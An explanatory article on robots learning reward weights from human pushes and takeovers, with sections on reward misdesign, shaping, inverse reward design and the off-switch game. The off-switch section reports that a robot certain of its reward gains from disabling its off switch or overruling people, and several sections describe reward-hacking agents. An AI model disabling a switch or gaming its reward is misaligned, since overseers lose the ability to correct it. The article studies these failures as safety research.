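# Learning a robot's reward from human corrections, and the risk of a fixed handcrafted reward

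## What a correction can change in a robot

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot revises how it does a task after a person intervenes. The person may push the robot's arm, take over the controls, or tell the robot what went wrong. Many robots plan by maximizing a reward function, a rule that scores their behavior and that designers usually write by hand. A handcrafted reward can omit or underweight something people care about, and the robot then accurately carries out the wrong plan. A correction provides evidence of the mistake while the robot is still working. How broadly it affects the robot's behavior depends on whether it changes the current motion, the rule that picks the robot's actions, or the reward itself.

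### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee to a table. A laptop lies along the way, and a person sits nearby. The example is adapted from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which studied how an arm should respond when someone pushes it during a task.

At any moment the arm is in some state, meaning the positions and velocities of its joints. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states the arm passes through, or plans to pass through, on its way to the table. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state; for an arm, the action is usually a set of motor torques. A feature is a measurable aspect of behavior that the reward can score, such as the cup's height above the table, the length of the path, or the time the cup spends over the laptop. Weights, written θ, are the numbers that say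 how much each feature counts. The reward of a whole trajectory is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ; θ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θ_NΦ_N(ξ)

Here Φ₁(ξ) is the total of feature 1 along the trajectory ξ, and so on up to feature N. A negative weight means that less of the feature is better. The robot cannot directly observe the weights θ that the person has in mind, so its planner searches for the trajectory that scores highest under an estimate, θ̂.

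In an example with invented numbers, the designer of the coffee robot thought about path length and gave it a weight of −1, but gave the cup's height a weight of 0. A cup that slips from high up will break, so the person also cares about height and gives both features a weight of −1. The robot can take two paths.

| Path | Length | Height | Reward under the robot's weights | Reward under the person's weights |
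|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The robot takes the high path, which is the right choice under its reward. The person sees the cup pass at shoulder height, reaches out and pushes the arm down.

### Changing only the motion

On most arms that people are meant to touch, the press changes nothing beyond the moment. These arms use impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan set out in *Impedance Control* (1985). The controller makes the arm behave as if a rubber band tied it to its planned position, in the image that *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) uses. Losey and colleagues implement a simple version:

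torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B is its damping, which stops the arm from bouncing. If a person applies a steady torque of 4 newton-meters to a joint and the stiffness is 20 newton-meters per radian, the joint moves by 4/20 = 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Halving the stiffness doubles the movement. When the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to the plan. This behavior is good for safety, and the resistance lets the person feel where the robot is heading. But the plan is still the high path, so the person has to keep holding the arm down or press it again a second later.

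Some controllers go a little further and change the planned path. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, describe a family of methods in which the robot shifts its next few waypoints in the direction of the push. The cup stays low for a short stretch, then returns to the old route. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that shared control, in which the person and the robot trade the roles of leader and follower, also corrects the motion temporarily and does not change the robot's long-term behavior.

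Losey and colleagues measured the effort of correcting a robot by asking ten people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. Each participant worked with an arm that used impedance control alone and with one that also revised its reward after each push. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less contact time, and it came closer to the desired behavior. Participants rated how well the robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning arm 5.1 on average and the other 1.7, but they did not find the learning arm any more predictable.

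The test conditions were favorable, though. The experimenters chose the "true" preference themselves and showed it to participants beforehand, only one weight was wrong in each task, and all ten participants had technical backgrounds. The test does show that springing back to a bad plan after a deliberate push wastes effort, although springing back is right if the person only bumped into the arm.

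### Changing the policy

A correction can instead change the policy. This is usually done when the policy is a neural network that turns camera images directly into actions, because there is no explicit reward to revise. The person takes over the controls, steers the arm down to the table and hands control back. The robot records what the person did in each state and trains the network to do the same. The next time the arm comes over this table too high, the robot should lower it without help.

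The network has learned to link particular situations to particular actions, and what it learned may not apply far beyond those situations. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OopsieRecover* with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. They collected five to eight takeovers for each of three simulated kitchen tasks and fine-tuned the model on them. Success rose by 40% when the scene was exactly as it had been during the takeovers. The gain did not carry over when the researchers moved the objects, or when they also changed the kitchen.

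Their own method left the network frozen. From each group of takeovers it inferred a scoring rule with a condition attached, such as keeping the mug clear of the coffee machine while placing it, and used the rule to choose among motions that the network proposed. On the mug task, with objects in new positions, this reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning had the same number of corrections or three times as many.)

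That large gap reflects more than the difference between learning a policy and learning a score, because the scoring method also received a description in words of each correction and a label for its type. Someone who says "keep the mug upright" has done part of the inference for the robot. The fine-tuning result is easier to interpret. A handful of takeovers taught the network what to do in those situations but not much about why.

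### Changing the reward

The robot can instead treat the press on the coffee arm as evidence about the weights. It compares its planned path with the one the person seems to have wanted, finds that the cup is lower in the second, makes the weight on height more negative, and plans again. With weights of −1 on both features, the low path now scores −0.9 and the high path −1.3, so the arm stays low for the rest of the trip without anyone holding it.

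A new reward changes the robot's policy and motion, because the planner derives both from the reward. But the motion can change without a change in policy, as when an arm under impedance control springs back. Retraining a network can also change its policy without changing any reward.

For the same reason, a learned reward can change a robot's behavior in places where the person never corrected it. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves closer to a second table after a person corrects it to move closer to the first. They did not measure this effect, but their simulations show the same mechanism within a single task, in which a simulated person pushed a robot away from a laptop. When the robot only adjusted its path after each push, the changes stayed local and had to accumulate. When it revised its reward weights, it avoided the laptop after four corrections and then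 followed the preferred route by itself.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) trained a linear score like the one above on some household and grocery-checkout tasks, then used it to rank trajectories for new tasks. It did better at first than a score trained from scratch, which caught up after enough feedback on the new tasks. The new tasks were harder when both the object and the surroundings had changed than when only one had.

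Even the head start depends on the robot attributing the correction to the right feature. If it puts the weight on height above the floor instead of height above the table, it will behave correctly at this table but badly at a taller one. A single push rarely shows which feature the person meant. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these effects could be the reason for the drag.

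### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from what they do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and met a difficulty that remains, which is that many rewards make the same behavior optimal. A reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes all behaviors equally good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) narrowed the search by assuming that the expert maximizes a weighted sum of known features, the form that the coffee robot uses.

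Many rewards can fit the same corrections, and this matters most when the learned reward has to work under new conditions. Rewards that lead to the same behavior now can lead to different behavior once actions have different effects, for instance after the arm gets a new motor or a heavier hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people act, a learned reward is not guaranteed to produce the right behavior after such a change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results that such transfer is possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method picks the dynamics in which another demonstration would be most informative. Corrections to one arm in one kitchen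 all come from the same dynamics, so they don't provide the variety these results require.

People are also imperfect. They push late, or too hard, or at a slant. Most of this research handles that with the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it for demonstrations, pushes, spoken instructions and even the off switch. If a person picks option c from a set of options, and R(c; θ) is the reward of the trajectory that c leads to, then

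P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / [sum of exp(β R(c′; θ)) over every option c′]

The number β says how reliably the person picks the better option. With only two options the formula shrinks to

P(low) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(low) − R(high)]))

In the example of the two coffee paths, suppose β is 5. A person who cares about height rates the low path 0.4 above the high one, so the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that they push the arm down. Someone who shares the robot's original weights rates the low path 0.1 below the high one, but the model still gives a probability of 0.38 that they push the arm down, through carelessness or a slip. If the robot began with even odds on the two kinds of person, the push should raise its probability that height matters from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.38), or about 70%, which makes one push decent but not strong evidence.

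The answer depends heavily on β. With β at 1 the same push leaves the robot at 56%, and with β at 20 it reaches 89%. At β = 0 every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing. Losey and colleagues observe that treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to setting β to 0. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as all the others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. This fits the percentages above, since a robot with a high β treats a clumsy push as a firm preference.

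Someone also has to decide which options the person was choosing among. Considering only two paths keeps the calculation simple, but a person with a hand on the arm could have moved it in any direction, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can distort the inference. The set of options also limits what a correction can reveal. In their small example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, a full demonstration shows that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, but a correction doesn't, because every corrected path ends there anyway.

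### Where these methods came from

Researchers turned to learning from corrections because they were dissatisfied with demonstrations. Most people struggle to guide an arm with seven joints through a perfect trajectory. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), the first version of the work by Jain and colleagues, the user only had to make the robot's proposed trajectory slightly better, by choosing a better one from a ranked list or moving a single waypoint. Computer scientists call this coactive learning. The robot updated how it scored trajectories between proposals, so the benefit came on the next attempt. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that a push is information about how the robot should be doing its task, and their robot revised its reward and replanned while it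 was still moving.

Takeovers come from a separate line of work, imitation learning. A network that only copies an expert drifts into situations the expert never showed it, and its errors then compound. DAgger, the algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), has the expert supply the right action in the states the learner reaches. This is awkward for human experts, who must name actions while not fully in control of the machine. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to step in. It was tested on driving rather than arm control. A car wove between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, and the expert took the wheel when the situation looked unsafe, steered back to safety and pressed a button to return control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers went into the new training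 data. The method learns no reward. Bahety and colleagues adapted it as their fine-tuning baseline eight years later.

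## Writing the starting reward, and what happens if it never changes

A robot that revises its reward after a push has to start from some reward, usually one that a designer wrote. In the coffee example, this handcrafted reward was a first estimate that a push could revise. A robot can also keep its handcrafted reward fixed for as long as it runs, so that changing its behavior means changing its code. Researchers who study learning from corrections often compare a robot that learns with one whose handcrafted reward stays fixed.

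The same formula can serve as a first estimate, a fixed objective or a comparison condition, but the requirements differ. A first estimate can be wrong as long as people's corrections can repair it, but a fixed objective has to be right in every situation the robot will meet, including those its designer never thought of. For a comparison condition, researchers may deliberately choose a wrong reward so that the learning robot has something to fix, in which case the result doesn't show how good ordinary handcrafted rewards are.

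### Ways to get it wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave a feature out. Researchers have published many rewards for driving, often weighted sums like the coffee robot's. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that counts progress toward the destination and ignores the passengers' experience. A car that maximizes it may accelerate and brake violently, because the passengers' discomfort doesn't lower its reward. Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of 0, as the coffee robot's designer did with height. That robot measures the cup's height, so a new weight can fix the mistake, but no choice of weights would help if it couldn't measure height.

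A reward can also have the right features and the wrong weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a safe drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The order looks sensible, but a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Under this reward, driving scores higher on average than parking for any car that completes more than five safe trips per crash.

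Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on real rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten closely (mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one paper described its task in full) and could do the sums for nine. Under seven of the nine rewards, a car that drives halfway and crashes scores higher than a car that stays parked. For the other two, they worked out how many kilometers per crash would make driving and staying parked equally good. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest favored driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real crash rates are beside the point.)

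Designers use such lenient penalties because a learning car that is penalized heavily for every crash may settle on never moving, and then it stops learning. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start with a reasonably good policy, or raise the crash penalty in stages to its true value, so that the final reward still matches what people want.

Reward shaping can also introduce mistakes. Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward arrives at the end of a long task, so designers add terms that reward behavior that usually leads to success. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers did this, with terms such as those for keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A robot can then increase its reward through these terms while doing the task worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.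 One team reported that its cars missed the optimal path partly because the reward favored staying in the center of the track.

### Helper terms that leave the best policy alone

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding toward a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 meters in radius. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short line of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. With no time limit, the bicycle can earn unlimited points by going back and forth, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

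Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which helper terms avoid this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ at 1, a step forward onto a position whose potential is 3 higher still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. The loop costs 2 points, exactly what it cost before the designer added anything.

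The same cancellation happens on any route. When F is summed along a trajectory with γ at 1, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). All routes from the same start to the same goal therefore get the same bonus, and their ranking doesn't change. With γ below 1 and a task that never ends, the bonus totals −Φ(start), which is again the same for every route. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies are identical with and without the extra term, and that no other form of extra term guarantees this for every task. Learning is easiest when the potential is close to the best total reward still obtainable from each state. A designer rarely knows that total, but when the task is to reach a goal, the negative of the remaining distance is a decent guess.

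Many robot rewards use the riskier form, in which the robot receives Φ itself at every step instead of the improvement in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping. If the coffee arm earns points at every step for having the cup near the table, it may score highest by hovering there and never putting the cup down. Hovering would earn it nothing if it got points only for bringing the cup closer.

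The guarantee applies only to the reward the designer started with. If that reward ignores the cup's height, good shaping only teaches the arm the high path sooner. The guarantee also requires designers to keep their helper terms separate from the true reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the driving papers that used shaping, and none described such a separation or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

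### How experts write rewards

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a robot on it, watch what it does and adjust. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their process worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported the same for 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed.

They then watched 30 people design a reward. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and the rest were master's students and one postdoc; all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at every step. The reward consisted of four numbers,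 one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was a good answer, and every learning algorithm on offer could learn from it.

Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. They thought being hungry but not thirsty was better than being thirsty but not hungry, so they gave those 0.3 and −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step. A trip to the food is followed by a walk back of up to nine steps, and the agent is both hungry and thirsty on many of them, getting −1 each time.

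Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to the habit of ranking states from good to bad and scoring them accordingly, which they saw in 83% of participants. But the agent maximizes its total reward over time, so it also matters how often it can collect each reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. Professionals may well do better, since the participants had only an hour and the chance of a ten-dollar bonus. But the participants also had only four numbers to choose, fewer than most robots need.

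Trial and error also fits a reward to the learning algorithm used in the trials. Of the 22 participants to whom this test applied, 15 had tried and discarded a reward that did markedly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 rewards for the same task using one learning algorithm, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A weight chosen by trial and error therefore partly reflects what happened to suit an algorithm, so a robot that treats it as a measure of what the designer values will sometimes be wrong.

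Better feedback helps designers write a reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners with advanced degrees adjust the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. All of them could see which landings an expert preferred and the total their current reward gave each landing. Six also saw an alignment score. Without ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the number of pairs of landings in which the reward gives the expert's favorite the higher total, and Q is the number in which it gives the other landing the higher total. The score runs from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping does not affect it when the landings share a starting point, so designers aren't penalized for adding harmless helper terms.

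Spacecraft trained on rewards from the five people without the score landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the six people with it. The standard error of the 20% figure is also 20 points, which is what one near-perfect reward and four useless ones would produce. The work was slow for both groups, with participants adjusting their weights an average of 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

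Language models now write some of these rewards. A program prompts a model for reward code, trains a simulated robot on it, feeds the results back and repeats. These rewards typically do far better on benchmarks than rewards that people wrote, but the benchmark usually has a handcrafted reward of its own, which can also be faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but most people would probably agree with them. To rule out some oddity of training, the researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and these earned a comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored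 well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers choose a reward largely by how the robot behaves where they test it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, build this fact into the robot. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the test environment:

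P(θ_written | θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ_test; θ))

Here ξ_test is the trajectory the robot follows in the test environment when it maximizes the written reward, and R(ξ_test; θ) is that trajectory's reward under the weights the designer intended. If the robot's behavior is partly random, the formula uses the average of R. This is the noisily rational model again, but the designer chooses among rewards instead of pushes.

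The coffee robot's designer gave height a weight of 0. Suppose the only other option was −1, and the robot starts with even odds on whether the designer cares about height. If the designer tested the arm only on a bench where every path kept the cup equally low, both weights would have produced the same motion, so the written 0 leaves the odds even. If instead the designer tested it with the high and low paths from the earlier table, and β is 5, a designer who doesn't care about height would write 0 with probability 0.62, and one who does care would write it with probability 0.12. The robot's probability that the designer cares about height then falls from 50% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.62), or 16%.

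In the bench case the robot still has to pick a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan cautiously, choosing the trajectory whose worst score across the plausible rewards is best. The high path scores −0.5 or −1.3, depending on which reward is right, and the low path scores −0.6 or −0.9. The low path has the better worst case, so the arm lowers the cup without anyone touching it. (The scores need a common reference point for this to work, because an arbitrary shift in how the designer measures a feature can otherwise change the cautious choice.)

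They tested the idea in simulation on a grid called Lavaland. Its designer planned for dirt, grass and a target but not for lava, which covers 5% of the squares in the robot's new environment. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. The robot that infers the intended reward mostly goes around the lava, even when it has no lava detector and works from 50 raw measurements per square. It does worse when the designer's reward relies on a terrain classifier, because the classifier has already labeled each lava square as dirt, grass or target.

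Booth and colleagues found evidence from human designers for the central assumption of inverse reward design, that a reward may work in some layouts and fail in others. In their study, 83% of participants submitted a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% submitted one that also worked when the two were farthest apart. The method is less able to handle errors that designers share, like the habit of ranking states, because its simple error model doesn't account for systematic bias. A cautious robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it to need to ask its designer questions.

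Later work gives the robot more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats each one as evidence about a single intended reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for environments in which the current reward may fail, so that the designer can revise it early. With simulated designers, this search did better than picking environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful case was a road with only two other vehicles, on which the autonomous car crashed.

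### What a veto is worth

A robot that is unsure of its reward has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for a person to allow or veto it. Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows which value is correct.

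| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the act and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting gains 4 points because the person blocks the act in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot needs only the aim of doing what is good for the person and some doubt about what that is, not a separate rule about obedience. The veto also has to depend on the act's value. If a coin flip decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth 1 point, less than the 2 points from acting at once.

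A robot that is certain the act is worth +10 expects 10 points whether or not the person can veto it, so it gains nothing from allowing the veto. If it thinks the person might veto by mistake, it expects more reward from disabling the switch. An arm with a fixed reward has the same kind of certainty, whether or not its reward is right.

But people make mistakes, so deferring to them can lose value. If the person makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40% this falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and above that rate the robot should act without waiting. If the robot were 95% sure that the act was good, the break-even error rate would be only 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

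The robot does this calculation with its own probabilities, which can be wrong. A robot that is 95% sure of a bad reward would wrongly overrule a person who errs one time in ten. The argument for accepting corrections therefore holds only if the robot's confidence is about right, and inverse reward design is one attempt to make it so.

### Ten people and a deliberately wrong reward

A person who pushes a robot's arm is rejecting its current motion and also giving it information about what to do instead. The cup-carrying experiment by Losey and colleagues, which Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2017, measured what happens when a robot does not use that information. The fixed-reward arm and the learning arm had the same controller and starting reward, and differed only in the learning rule, which the next section explains.

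Participants worked with both arms in balanced order. With each arm, they did a practice task and then attempted each of the three tasks twice. Each motion took 15 seconds. The reward had two features, speed and the one the task was about, and the experimenters deliberately set the starting reward wrong.

The study therefore measures how much harm a wrong reward does, but not how often handcrafted rewards are wrong. The failure rates from Booth and colleagues and from Knox and colleagues don't show how often this happens with robot arms, because they come from a grid puzzle and from driving research. The study also didn't include a task in which the starting reward was right, where a stray bump could only have made the learning arm worse.

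The learning arm's advantages in force (F(1,116) = 86.29), contact time (F = 75.52) and task cost (F = 21.85) were all statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Task cost is how far the feature that needed correcting ended up from its value on the ideal path. The F statistic compares the difference between the two arms with the leftover variation, so these values indicate how reliable each difference was, not how large.

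On every scale in the survey, higher is better.

| Survey measure | Fixed reward | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Participants also found that the learning arm took significantly less effort to correct. The last two rows cover predictability, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest gain there. The fixed-reward arm was at least consistent, since it sprang back every time. People improved slightly with it on their second attempt, which Losey and colleagues take as a hint that it is easier to get used to. The learning arm changed its plan while someone was still holding it, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to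 fall into another mode".

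## Turning a push into a new reward

The learning arm in the cup-carrying experiment used a method that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017 and Losey and colleagues later described in full. The method converts the force of a person's hand on the arm into new reward weights, fast enough for the arm to change its plan during the task.

### The person's weights as a hidden state

The person knows the weights θ, but the robot doesn't. Losey and colleagues treat θ as part of the system's state, alongside the joint positions and velocities. The robot can measure its joints but can learn about θ only from pushes, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving it exactly would give the robot the best response to any push.

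At each moment the robot earns

r = θ·φ(x) − λ‖u_h‖²

where φ(x) lists the features of the current state x, and θ·φ(x) is their weighted sum. The torque that the person applies is u_h, and λ is a positive number. The second term charges the robot for the person's effort, so a robot that needs constant guidance scores badly even if the cup ends up in the right place.

To learn from a push, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be under each possible θ. Losey and colleagues use the noisily rational model again:

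P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

Here u_r is the robot's own torque, and Q is the total reward from this moment on if the arm moves under the combined torque now and behaves perfectly afterward. If a person wants the cup low, pressing down gives a higher Q, so they are likely to press down.

Solving this problem exactly would take far too long. For an arm with seven joints and a reward with three features, the state has 17 continuous numbers (seven positions, seven velocities and three weights). The robot would have to plan for every belief about θ it could reach, and it has at most a few seconds to do so. Losey and colleagues point to a toy problem whose state has only four numbers, which recent solvers could not solve exactly within one second.

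### Three approximations

The first step is to separate estimation from control. The robot plans as if it were about to learn θ at the next time step, so it has two smaller problems to solve: estimating θ from the pushes so far, and finding the best motion for that estimate. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. It also never relies on the person to move the arm, which is an advantage because the person would rather not have to intervene.

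The robot also keeps only the most probable estimate of the weights, instead of a probability for every possible θ. This saves much computation, but the robot keeps no record of how sure it is. A robot that is 55% sure that height matters plans the same motion as one that is 99% sure, and it lacks the uncertainty that gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to accept a veto. Ngui and colleagues mention a later version that tracks uncertainty over the weights, and another that learns more robustly from noisy pushes.

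Finally, the robot compares whole trajectories instead of calculating Q, which would require solving the planning problem separately for many values of θ. It plans one trajectory under its current estimate of θ, guesses which trajectory the person would have preferred, and compares their features.

### From a push to an intended trajectory

A push lasts a moment and acts on the arm at one point of its path. The robot extends it to the rest of the path with

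ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

where ξ_r is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_h is the intended trajectory. U_h contains the person's torque at the current time step and zeros at all the others.

The larger the number μ is, the farther the path bends for a given force. As μ approaches zero, the path hardly bends at all. This step comes from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), which compares μ to an admittance, a measure of how fast something moves in response to a given force.

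The matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Suppose a path has five waypoints, all 40 cm above the table, and the person presses the middle one down by 10 cm. (The real method works with joint angles instead of heights.) If A were the identity matrix, only the middle waypoint would move, and the new heights would be 40, 40, 30, 40 and 40. The arm would have to dip suddenly and jump back up. Losey and colleagues instead choose an A that penalizes changes in velocity between the old path and the new one, which ties each waypoint to its neighbors. The ends stay fixed and the heights become 40, 35, 30, 35 and 40.

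The choice of A affects what the robot learns as well as how smooth the path looks. The sudden dip lowers the waypoints by 10 cm in total and the smooth bend lowers them by 20 cm, so the same press provides twice as much evidence about height with the smooth bend. The designer's choice of A determined the positions of the other waypoints, which the person never specified.

Losey and O'Malley originally used the bend to control the arm, without any learning. Their method changes only a short stretch of the upcoming path and assumes that the person will keep pushing with the same force. It favors bends with little jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because human reaching movements also have little jerk. It keeps the position and velocity at both ends of the stretch unchanged, so the person doesn't feel a sudden jump in force. In their experiments on a haptic device, people used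 less force and moved better with this method than with impedance control alone.

Bending the trajectory this way doesn't suit every correction. Losey and colleagues note that preferences about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near a person, would need a different way to infer the intended trajectory.

### From the intended trajectory to new weights

The robot now assumes that the person chose ξ_h because it has a high reward and isn't too far from the existing plan, since large changes take effort:

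P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total of this expression over every trajectory the person could have wanted. That is too slow, so Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which estimates the total from the shape of the expression around one trajectory. They use ξ_r and get

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

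The robot looks for the θ that makes the observed push most probable. It can take the logarithm of that probability and drop the last term, which doesn't contain θ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, this leaves θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). This expression has no maximum, because doubling any weights that give ξ_h a higher reward than ξ_r doubles its value.

The starting reward keeps the weights from growing without limit. The robot assumes before any push that the person's weights are probably near the starting weights θ̂⁰, with a bell curve of variance α around them. It then looks for the θ that maximizes

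θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / (2α)

Setting the slope to zero gives θ = θ̂⁰ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). If the robot treats several pushes as independent pieces of evidence, their feature differences simply add up, so it can apply the same step to its latest estimate after each one:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot raises the weight of any feature whose total is higher on the intended trajectory than on the robot's own, and lowers the weight of any feature whose total is lower. The learning rate, α, is larger when the designer trusts the starting weights less, because a wider bell curve lets one push move them further. The size of each step also depends on the feature's units, so Losey and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1.

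This simplicity has two drawbacks. Laplace's method is accurate only near the trajectory it expands around, and ξ_r may be far from the best trajectory for weights that differ a lot from the current estimate. The final rule also doesn't make smaller updates as corrections accumulate. A push that changes the features by a given amount moves the weights just as far the hundredth time as the first, and learning stops only when the person stops pushing.

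### The full loop

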